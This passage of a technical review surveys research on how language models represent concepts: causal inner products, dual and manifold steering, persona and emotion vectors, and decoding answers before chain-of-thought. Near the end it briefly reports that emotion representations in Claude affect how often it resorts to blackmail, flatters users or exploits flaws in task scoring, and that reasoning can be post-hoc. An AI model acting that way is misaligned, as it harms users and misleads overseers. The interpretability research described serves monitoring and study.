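They then computed the causal inner product between each pair of concept vectors. Most values were close to zero, with larger ones among related concepts, such as the different verb forms. To their surprise, the ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2. They suggest this may be a side effect of how training initialises or regularises the vectors. The ordinary inner product did worse in some cases, giving the common⇒uncommon vector large products with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model,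 the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the ordinary one did not.

The measurement test used passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish vector, built only from word pairs, separated the French activations from the Spanish ones, but the male⇒female vector did not.

To test intervention, they used ChatGPT-4 to generate prompts that "king" should follow, such as "Long live the", and kept the 15 for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. They then added increasing amounts of Cov(u)⁻¹r to the final activation. The male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" about the same. The lowercase⇒uppercase vector did the reverse, and French⇒Spanish changed neither. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because all 15 prompts measure the same quantity. Adding a vector s at the final step shifts the log-odds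 of "queen" over "king" by s·(u("queen") − u("king")) whatever the prompt.

The most likely next word does depend on the prompt. After "Long live the", the top word changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", it became "woman", with "queen" second.

### What the theorem assumes

Many properties that researchers want to control don't correspond to pairs of words. Lee and colleagues cite the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which has no natural opposite. Honesty is also hard to represent with word pairs, because the same word can be an honest answer to one question and a lie in reply to another, so the output word alone doesn't show whether the answer is honest.

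The theorem also requires many concepts. To fix the steering vector for gender in LLaMA-2, there must be 4,095 other concepts, all separable from gender, whose vectors together with gender's span the whole space. The formula for M requires 4,096 concepts that are all separable from one another. Park and colleagues examined 27, several of which are not separable. But if a model has more than 4,096 concepts that are all separable from one another, each with its own vector, no causal inner product can exist, because a 4,096-dimensional space has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors.

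Even when a causal inner product exists, it is not unique. The requirement that separable concepts be perpendicular leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they pick the values that give the simplest formula. The choice has limited effect on steering, because the lemma already fixes the direction of each steering vector when there are enough concepts. It does affect the lengths of concept vectors and the angles between concepts that are not separable, such as English⇒French and French⇒German.

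The restriction to the final layer is more serious. Researchers usually steer in the middle of a network, where the softmax formula does not apply, and Park and colleagues leave those layers to future work. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs cover the last layer, but experiments tend to find the most accurate probes and most effective steering at intermediate layers. In one 28-layer model, both worked best at layer 15 for a range of behaviours including refusal and sycophancy. Lee and colleagues regard why intermediate layers work better as an open problem.

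They also show that using the same vector v for reading and steering joins the three claims at any layer, without a causal inner product. Adding αv then raises the reading h·v by α‖v‖². But this result, like the guarantee that Buurmeijer and colleagues gave for their controller, concerns only the reading and implies nothing about what the model will do.

### Is the orthogonality meaningful?

Critics objected in 2024 that the near-zero inner products may be weak evidence of what the model has learned. In Lee and colleagues' summary of the objection, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and multiplying by the inverse covariance can make concept vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts aren't causally separable.

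To see why, suppose a vocabulary has fewer words than the space has dimensions, and no unembedding vector is a combination of the others. In the transformed coordinates, all the words are then the same distance apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The step from "king" to "queen" is therefore exactly perpendicular to any step that shares no word with it, such as the step from "spoon" to "Tuesday", whatever the words mean.

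LLaMA-2 has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions, so the result isn't exact there. But the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, which would also look like zero on a chart. Even some of the larger values among related concepts could arise from shared words. For example, the pairs ("accept", "accepts") and ("accept", "accepted") belong to different verb concepts but share "accept". In the small case, the steps from "accept" to the other two words are sides of an equilateral triangle, so their cosine is 0.5.

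The subspace claim still has real support despite this objection. In the small case, the step from "king" to "queen" would also be perpendicular to the step from "actor" to "actress", so a concept's pairs would share no direction. In LLaMA-2, the pairs clearly share a direction for 26 of the 27 concepts. The near-zero products between concepts, however, are weak evidence that the inner product respects causal separability. The objection does not affect the theorem itself, which is conditional on a causal inner product existing.

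Lee and colleagues also describe a reply about nested categories, such as mammals within animals. According to the reply, the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and this fails if a random vector replaces the vector for "animal". Lee and colleagues find this unconvincing. A random vector r is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "mammal", so the dot product of ("mammal" − r) with r is close to −‖r‖² rather than zero, simply because r has nonzero length. One can add that nested categories pass the test almost automatically. If all word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, and each category's vector were the average of its words, the relation would hold exactly for any group of words and any subgroup, however arbitrary.

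Yao and colleagues think the dispute shows the value of stating the geometry openly. Once the inner product is explicit, the two sides can debate whether it supports the claim of orthogonality.

### Steering with probabilities in mind

Theorem 2.5 protects the odds between the words of a pair, but it also allows the probability of words outside the pairs to change, which matters in practice. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier approach for this reason and measure changes in probabilities instead.

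They begin by asking how far apart two activations are. Their answer is that two activations are close if the model makes similar predictions from them. The usual measure of this is the KL divergence, which is the average of log P(y)/Q(y) over words y drawn from P, and equals zero only when the distributions P and Q are the same. Let F(h) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(h·u(y)) over all words, so that P(y) = exp(h·u(y) − F(h)). Then the KL divergence from the predictions at h to those at k is

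KL(P_h ‖ P_k) = F(k) − F(h) − ∇F(h)·(k − h)

The right-hand side is the gap between F at the point k and the estimate of F(k) one would get by extending a flat tangent plane from h. Mathematicians call a distance of this form a *Bregman divergence*. It gives every activation a second set of coordinates, the gradient

φ(h) = ∇F(h) = the average of u(y), weighted by the predicted probabilities

The activation h is the *primal* coordinate of a prediction, and φ(h) is its *dual* coordinate. Moving in a straight line gives different results in the two systems. At the midpoint between the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog", an image-matching model gave the highest probability to an image of a black-and-white dog, which fits both descriptions. At the midpoint between the dual coordinates, the model spread its probability over images that fit either description.

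A probe's weight vector β has the same type as an unembedding vector, since both produce numbers by multiplication with h. Park and colleagues argue that we should therefore add it to the dual coordinate, which is an average of unembedding vectors. Ordinary steering and *dual steering* are then

ordinary: h_t = h_0 + tβ

dual: φ(h_t) = φ(h_0) + tβ

An example with three words shows how ordinary and dual steering differ. Let u("father") = (−1, 1), u("mother") = (1, 1) and u("friend") = (0, 0), and start from h = (−2, 0). The rounded probabilities are 87 percent for "father", 2 percent for "mother" and 12 percent for "friend". To make "father" and "mother" equally likely, ordinary steering along (1, 0) moves the activation to (0, 0), where each of the three words has a probability of 33 percent. This almost triples the probability of "friend", which has nothing to do with gender. Dual steering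 adds a multiple of (1, 0) to the average unembedding vector, so it doesn't change that vector's second entry, which is the combined probability of "father" and "mother". The activation moves to about (0, 1.32), where "father" and "mother" each have 44 percent and "friend" still has 12 percent.

Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations for which the probe gives a chosen reading, dual steering finds the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions, if such an activation exists. Under the same constraint, Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller minimizes Euclidean distance from the original activation, and the solution is ordinary steering.

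Under two more assumptions, minimising the KL divergence while fixing the probe's reading also minimises off-target change. The first assumption is that the probe's reading fully determines the probability of the concept. The second is that the model's predictions separate into a choice of concept value and a distribution over everything else, so that the probability ratio of "mother" to "father" is the same as that of "aunt" to "uncle". The KL divergence then splits into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. Fixing the probe's reading fixes the concept part, so only the off-target part is left to minimise. No matching result holds for ordinary steering.

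In practice, the method takes many small steps. Each step Δh solves

Cov[u | h] Δh = εβ

where ε is a small number and Cov[u | h] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's current predictions. The steering vector of 2024 has almost the same form, Cov(u)⁻¹r, but with every word in the vocabulary weighted equally. The two agree at h = 0, where all words are equally likely. Dual steering can therefore be seen as a version of the causal inner product that changes with the context.

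This covariance is hard to invert when the model is nearly certain of the next word, because only a few unembedding vectors contribute to it. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" are likely, the covariance has no information about the change from male to female. Park and colleagues first spread the predictions over more words, then add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. They also keep only the 20,000 most likely tokens, to reduce the computation needed to recompute the covariance at every step.

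They tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-3-4B, using three changes of verb form and a change from English to French, and on the image-matching model MetaCLIP-2. They compared it with ordinary steering along the same vectors, stopping when the target concept reached a probability of 99.99 percent. During steering, they measured the total probability of the counterfactual pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution and changes in its ranking. Dual steering did better overall on all three measures. The paper shows the improvement as curves and doesn't give a single number for its size. In one example, the aim was to turn the predicted verb into the third person after the text "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering shifted probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while ordinary steering gave much of it to the word "to" during the shift.

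The advantage was smaller when the steering vector was the difference between the average activations of two groups of contexts. With these vectors, ordinary steering often kept the total probability of the pairs roughly constant and disturbed the off-target distribution little, though it still changed the ranking. This fits the results of Marks and Tegmark and of Sadeghi and Becker at earlier layers, where differences of averages often steered better than probe weights. A difference of averages is a displacement between activations, so it is the right type of vector to add to an activation.

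The assumption about the probe did not strictly hold in these experiments. For the same probe reading, activations produced by dual steering usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural activations did. The tests also covered only next-word probabilities and image rankings at the output, so they do not show whether dual steering would improve longer texts or work in the middle layers.

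### How researchers now state the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, is contradicted by curved representations, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version holds that networks represent some features as directions. No experiment can refute it, because any counterexample could be one of the features it doesn't cover.

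Lee and colleagues' own definition avoids this problem because it ties each claim to one model, layer, property and set of inputs, and distinguishes between a property being decodable and the model using it. The exact choice of property can determine whether a probe succeeds. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99 percent when classifying them as "my piece" or "your piece".

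By this standard, the 2024 theorem is a claim about use, but only at the last layer and for concepts defined by word pairs. Lee and colleagues consider it too limited for a general definition, since most probing studies test whether a property is linearly separable at an intermediate layer.

Yao and colleagues would add one more item to the list, namely which changes of coordinates leave the representation "the same". The more changes we allow, the fewer quantities keep their meaning:

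| Permitted changes of coordinates | Examples of what keeps its meaning |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Which subspace a set of directions spans |
| Rotations and reflections, uniform scaling, shifts | Cosines and angles between directions |
| Rotations and reflections, shifts | Lengths, including the size of a steering vector |

Under this scheme, comparing a probe with a steering vector by their cosine requires choosing how to measure angles, and adding the probe's weights to an activation also requires choosing how to measure lengths.

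In a standard attention block, one can transform the queries and keys in ways that cancel out, which changes the cosines between keys but not the function the network computes. Those cosines are therefore not a property of that function. The same transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, where most steering takes place, so it gives no reason to reject angles there. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network has only one set of parameters and that its angles are facts about it, but they hold that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion has to show that the angles are stable across training runs.

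## Curved surfaces as the shared structure

When days of the week are arranged around a circle, no single steering vector can represent "one day later", whichever probe or inner product is used. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, propose that reading and control share the curve itself. They argue that a concept's activations and the model's outputs for that concept trace the same shape. An intervention that follows the shape of the activations should then produce outputs like those the model gives without intervention.

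### Circles and helices

Engels and colleagues had already described the circle of days in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They found that Mistral 7B places the days at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure. When they replaced the model's own representation of the day with a point on the circle, the model's behaviour changed, so the circle was more than a pattern that a probe could detect.

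In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three language models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, they found that the models represent numbers as helices, which are circles stretched along another direction. The models add by combining angles, a method called the "Clock" algorithm. On a circle with ten positions, for example, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, or a full turn plus 72. The number at 72 degrees is 2, which is the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this account by intervening on the models' activations.

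Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of Wurgaft's co-authors work, calls its research programme on such shapes "neural geometry". *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026), the opening post of Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), lists further examples, including a surface of colours ordered by hue, saturation and lightness, and a shape in a genomic model that follows the tree of life. The post compares these shapes to a computer program's data structures, which one has to know to follow what the program does. Other posts in the series cover steering, arithmetic, and whether sparse autoencoders can capture curved structure.

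### Two curves for the days of the week

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Seven starting days and seven increments make 49 questions, seven for each correct answer. They recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32 and reduced it to 64 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most.

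Next they averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve, a cubic spline, through the seven averages. This curve is the *activation manifold*. They placed each average on the curve by its angle in the plane of the two strongest components, where the averages already formed a loop, and did not impose calendar order.

For the outputs, they kept eight probabilities per question, one for each day and one for everything else, and again averaged by correct answer. To compare the averages they used the *Hellinger distance*, which for two distributions p and q is

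d(p, q) = (1/√2) · ‖√p − √q‖

Here √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Taking square roots places every distribution on a sphere, where ordinary geometry applies. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second closed curve on this sphere.

The outputs form a circle because the model gives small probabilities to neighbouring days. Suppose it gives the correct day 80 percent and each neighbouring day 10 percent. The Hellinger distance is then 0.66 between the distributions for Monday and Tuesday, 0.95 between Monday and Wednesday, and 1 between Monday and Thursday. If the model always gave the correct day 100 percent, every pair of days would be at distance 1 and the outputs would not form a circle.

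Wurgaft and colleagues did the same with the months of the year, letters of the alphabet and ages ("Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?"). Letters and ages don't wrap around, so their curves are open. Here the researchers did supply the order.

### Three tests

They compared the two curves in three ways, each time with a straight line through activation space as the alternative.

| Task | Correlation with distances on the output curve: activation curve / straight line | Departure from natural outputs: activation curve / straight line | Fit to the activation curve (R²): reverse search / straight line |
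|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The first test compares distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve, without any intervention. Two values that are far apart along the activation curve are also far apart along the output curve, much more consistently than straight-line distances would suggest.

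Some of this agreement is built in, however. Both curves pass through the same values in the same order, and distance along a curve is a sum of steps. If the steps are fairly even in length, the two sets of distances will correlate strongly even if the order is arbitrary. This applies especially to letters and ages, where the correlation is almost perfect. The weekday activations are stronger evidence because they fell into calendar order even though nothing imposed that order.

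The second test is steering. Let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations for the starting value and the target, and let s be the function that turns a position u on the curve into an activation. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two methods set the activation to

straight line: (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

manifold steering: s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are the positions of h₀ and h₁ on the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues stopped at 50 points along each path and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts. On the way from Monday to Thursday, manifold steering moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight line cuts across the inside of the circle, and there the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the weekday case, the straight path leads at times to words that aren't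 days at all.

At each point along the path, the researchers measured the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the output curve, then added up these distances. They used −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is closely related to the Hellinger distance. Manifold steering stayed about 2.8 times closer to natural outputs on average.

This measure evaluates the path that steering takes. Both methods end at essentially the same target, so the measure offers little help in choosing between them to someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday". The curve also passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where one would expect natural outputs for those days. The methods also differ in how much of the activation they replaced. Straight-line steering replaced all of it, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation.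 For weekdays this should hardly matter, because activations from 49 questions can vary in at most 48 directions, and the 64 components can capture all of them. For ages, with 909 questions, it could explain part of the gap.

The third test works backwards, from outputs to activations. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce those outputs. They then used R² to measure how closely this path followed the activation curve, where 1 means the path lies exactly on the curve. The search began from the straight line, so the starting point did not favour the curve. The path still moved a good part of the way towards it, though less than halfway in the case of ages.

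This result is the most interesting of the three, and it also depends most on how the test was set up. The search could change only the first 32 of the 64 components in which the researchers had fitted the activation curve. It couldn't explore most of the 4,096 dimensions, where other activations might give the same outputs without resembling anything the model computes on its own. Such activations may exist even within the 32 components, since for months, letters and ages the researchers added a small penalty on activations of unusual length to keep the search from drifting into what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". The R² also ignores movement outside the directions in which the activation curve extends. The result therefore shows that, among activations that vary in the usual ways, those on the curve are roughly the ones that produce natural outputs, but it doesn't rule out that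 other activations produce the same outputs.

### Three ways to measure length

Wurgaft and colleagues bring the three kinds of path under one description. Each is a shortest path, but under a different definition of length. The causal inner product of the previous section used one matrix M everywhere. A *Riemannian metric* uses a matrix G(h) that may change from point to point, and gives a path π the length

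L(π) = ∫ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt

where π′(t) is the path's velocity at t. They propose three choices of G:

- **Flat:** G_I = I, the identity matrix. Every step costs its ordinary length, so shortest paths are straight lines.
- **Density:** G_E(h) = (α·e^(−E(h)) + β)⁻¹·I, where E(h) is low where natural activations are common and high where they are rare, and α and β are positive constants. Steps through sparsely populated regions cost more.
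- **Pullback:** G_F(h) = J_F(h)ᵀ g_y(F(h)) J_F(h) + εI. Here F is the map from activations to outputs, J_F is its matrix of derivatives, g_y measures length among the outputs, and ε is a small positive number. A step costs as much as the change in output that it causes.

The density metric can make a curved path shorter than a straight one. For example, let α = 0.99 and β = 0.01, and let e^(−E) be 1 on a circle of radius 1 and 0 everywhere else. The matrix is then I on the circle and 100·I off it, so each step off the circle is ten times as long. Under this metric, the path halfway round the circle has length 3.14, while the path straight across has length 20.

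The pullback metric is closer to what someone steering a model cares about. At the final layer, with the whole vocabulary counted as output, it is proportional to the covariance matrix used in dual steering, apart from the ε term. But for weekdays, the output is eight probabilities with only seven degrees of freedom, so at least 4,089 of the 4,096 dimensions have no immediate effect on it, and moving along them adds almost no length to a path under this metric. The formula also has no term that keeps the path near natural activations. If the density and pullback metrics agree on the same paths, as Wurgaft and colleagues argue, the agreement is an empirical finding about the model, and the evidence for it is the reverse search with the restrictions described above.

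Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out that the pullback metric was written down but never computed explicitly, and that fitting the curve requires labelled averages and deciding beforehand whether the concept wraps around. They trained a network to approximate the pullback metric from the model's outputs, without labels on individual prompts, and tested it on the same four tasks. By the same measure of departure from natural outputs, their paths did 12 times better than the baselines on weekdays and 2.4 times better on months, but worse on letters and ages. So for weekdays, a curve through the average activations is not the path that keeps the outputs most natural. *FishBack* (2026) makes the related objection that a fitted curve takes its geometry from data rather than from the model, and derives a metric directly from the model.

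### A grid of words and a car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to two dimensions with a task where the model must learn the arrangement from the prompt. They placed 25 unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", on a 5 by 5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk over it. With enough context, the model learns to predict words next to the current one on the grid, and its activations form a somewhat bulged grid. Distances along the fitted activation surface correlated with distances along the fitted output surface at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a larger, cylindrical arrangement, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

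Steering along one coordinate of the surface moved the prediction up or down the grid and left its horizontal position almost unchanged, while steering along the other moved it horizontally with little vertical change. The paper shows these small off-target effects in plots but gives no single number for them. The researchers used the true grid coordinates to fit the surface, but the model can't have learned from its training text that "film" lies next to "rain" on this grid. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as a sign that the shape of the activations constrains the outputs, rather than both merely reflecting the same training data.

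Another experiment used a small vision model trained on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. The model takes a frame and an action as input and predicts the next frame. Its activations for different car positions lie along a curve that folds back on itself, so two distant positions can have similar activations. Distances measured along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the "behaviour" curve, compared with 0.06 for distances measured in a straight line.

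In this experiment, though, the behaviour distribution is not an output of the model. The researchers computed it from the activation's distances to the average activations for each position:

p_b = softmax over b of ( −‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5 )

where v is the activation and μ_b is the average for position b. Two curves of which one is a function of the other can be expected to match. The reverse search has the same problem. With 128 positions and only 64 numbers in the activation, a distribution pins down the activation that produced it, at least locally, so a search that matches the distribution will recover the activation. It did so, ending at an average distance of 0.29 from the curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line.

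The predicted frames are better evidence, because the model does produce them. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve, the car rolled smoothly up the hill. When they moved it along a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. Goodfire adds that some straight lines cross another part of the curve on the way, and the car then appears at the position corresponding to that part.

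### How late in the network the curve is

Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 to make sure the model had finished computing the concept. Goodfire finds the match between activations and outputs striking because the two "need not align at all". That is true in general, but alignment is more likely four layers before the end in tasks where the concept is also the output, because the activation at the last token is already close to encoding the answer. The code-fence vector that Galeone and colleagues built from the scores of two tokens raised a similar difficulty.

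Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested how much this choice matters. On the same weekday questions, they steered around a fitted ring at the starting day's token in layer 2, and then at the answer position in layer 28. In layer 28 the output changed smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. In layer 2 it changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and then shifting abruptly between days. A small push along the ring at layer 2 had 3.56 times as much effect on layer 28 between days as at a day. The comparison changes both the layer and the token, but in other sentences the unevenness grew steadily from layer to layer, which suggests that the later layers pull the activation towards one of seven states.

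If the ring is continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should represent something. Time of day is the obvious candidate, since Engels and colleagues had seen "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues also found this shift, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. When they steered sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" up to halfway towards the next day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

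As sentences became less definite about which of two days they meant, activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. Uncertainty had its own dimension, as it did in an experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They made the model less sure of its answer by using larger increments, and the activations formed a series of separate circles arranged like the rings of a cylinder.

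Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday ring is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently, and that low sensitivity has not been shown to reliably mark the activations a model naturally produces. Their result is compatible with much of the steering evidence, since one can still read the day from its position on the ring and change it by moving to another position. But it casts doubt on whether the positions between days mean anything, as they would if the ring were a curve rather than a set of points.

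### Whether the model computes with the circle

A model could store its answers on a circle without using the circle to find them. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the same Llama model answers questions about weekdays, months and hours in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which shares many authors with the manifold-steering paper. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than rotating six places around the circle of months.

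They traced this by patching small subspaces of the activation at the last token. Up to the feed-forward block of layer 18, they could change the starting month and the increment separately. After that block, the result had appeared, and changing either input no longer worked well. Yet probes could not reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. When they patched the activation for "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across such month questions, the patched model never named a month, and it gave the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100.

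The circle that Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 appears only after the model has worked out the answer. Reading and control share a variable there, the answer day, but the circle is not the mechanism that gets the model from Monday to Wednesday.

The addition itself also involves circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, rather than seven or twelve. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to read the total's position on these circles. They then used the probes' weight vectors to write a different total into questions about weekdays, months and hours, and the answers shifted accordingly. This is good evidence for a shared curved structure, because the same directions could be used to read a quantity in one task and control it in others, in the middle of the network and before the model had computed the answer. However, they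 had to enlarge the circles tenfold to shift the answers, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

### More abstract concepts

Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts they have not tested. These are harder to study than weekdays because the outputs do not name the concept, so there may be no output curve from which to read its shape. The behaviour also unfolds over whole sentences, while the experiments looked only at the next token. For weekdays and ages, the researchers knew in advance how the values relate to each other, but there is no agreed ordering of kinds of sycophancy. The researchers allow that the right description of such concepts may combine several shapes, or may not be geometric at all.

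The manifold-steering paper acknowledges that all its experiments set the output directly. It says the most interesting kinds of control would change an intermediate quantity, such as the shape an image model assigns to an object before estimating the object's weight. The addition result comes closer to this than anything in that paper.

Some early work examines less orderly concepts. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compares straight-line distances with distances under a learned metric and reports many regions where the two differ substantially, including for concepts such as corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. This is evidence that the activations are curved, but that is only half of what a shared geometry requires. *PersonaManifold* (2026) applies curved steering to the personas a model can adopt. Between some pairs of personas, the straight line passes through regions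 where no observed persona lies, and the model becomes incoherent. Between other pairs, the surface is nearly flat, so the curved and straight paths almost coincide.

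## Cases where one direction both reads and steers

Curves suit properties whose values have an order, such as days and ages. For character traits, emotions and yes-or-no answers, researchers usually look for a single direction, and several recent studies used the same vector to read and change the property. In a much-cited earlier paper from 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates whether a chat model refuses a request.

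### Character traits

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* to monitor and control a language model's character. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It collects two contrasting groups of activations and subtracts one average from the other. Researchers can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait, for instance after fine-tuning has accidentally shifted a model's character. Researchers later built ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality traits, and found that they can be combined by simple algebra.

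A persona vector is a difference of averages, like the vectors that often steered better than probe weights in earlier experiments. The studies of emotions and answers described next also start from this kind of vector, which is suited to steering, and find that it reads well too.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who experiences it. The researchers averaged the activations over these stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. The paper uses the same vectors for steering and for reading, though it sometimes calls them "emotion probes" when reading.

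The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers increased the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

To compare reading with steering, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They asked the model to choose one activity from every pair, presented in both orders, and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They also asked separately how it would feel about each activity and read the emotion vectors at the words describing it. The readings for "blissful" correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and those for "hostile" at −0.74.

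The researchers then added an emotion vector at the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. On the standard Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose that activity 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector's readings tracked the original ratings.

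That last figure is the strongest evidence here that reading and control go together, since it covers many vectors. But the 35 vectors are not independent tests, because they differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. Much of the correlation could come from pleasant vectors raising ratings and unpleasant ones lowering them. The researchers also intervened strongly, adding vectors half as long as a typical activation in several layers. And because they added them at the words describing an activity, the vectors may have changed how the model represented the activity rather than its preference for it.

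Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state, one that a character has even when the conversation doesn't call for it. They trained a logistic-regression probe on dialogues in which characters express, hide or don't mention an emotion. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect that the probe learned quirks of its training data. The story-based vectors do generalise to ordinary text, but they track the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase rather than a lasting state.

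The paper reports that emotion representations also affect how often Claude resorts to blackmail, flatters users or exploits flaws in a task's scoring. It calls this influence "functional emotions" and does not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support even for the functional claim. Emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, but the vectors change the model's output without comparable effects. A vector can therefore be used to read and steer what we call desperation without working as desperation does in people.

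### Answers that precede the reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether the answer is present in the activations before the reasoning begins. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

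Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon. To get their vector, they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". To predict the model's answer to a new question, they scored the question by the cosine between its activation and this vector. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" question gets a higher score than a random "no" question.

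The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social acceptability, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models probably work out many of those answers while writing.

Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding multiples of the same vector at every token it generated, aiming to reverse answers that were originally correct. An abstract of the work on the ICML website, titled *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that steering reversed over 50 percent of answers. The full paper shows the rates only as curves and says that steering "often" reverses answers.

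Reversing 50 percent of answers is weak evidence by itself, because a model reduced to guessing between two answers would also change about half of its answers. Random vectors of the same length as the answer vector, and perpendicular to it, leveled off at around that rate. The better evidence is that the answer vector reversed more answers than the random vectors did in every combination. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because the random vectors reversed fewer of their answers.

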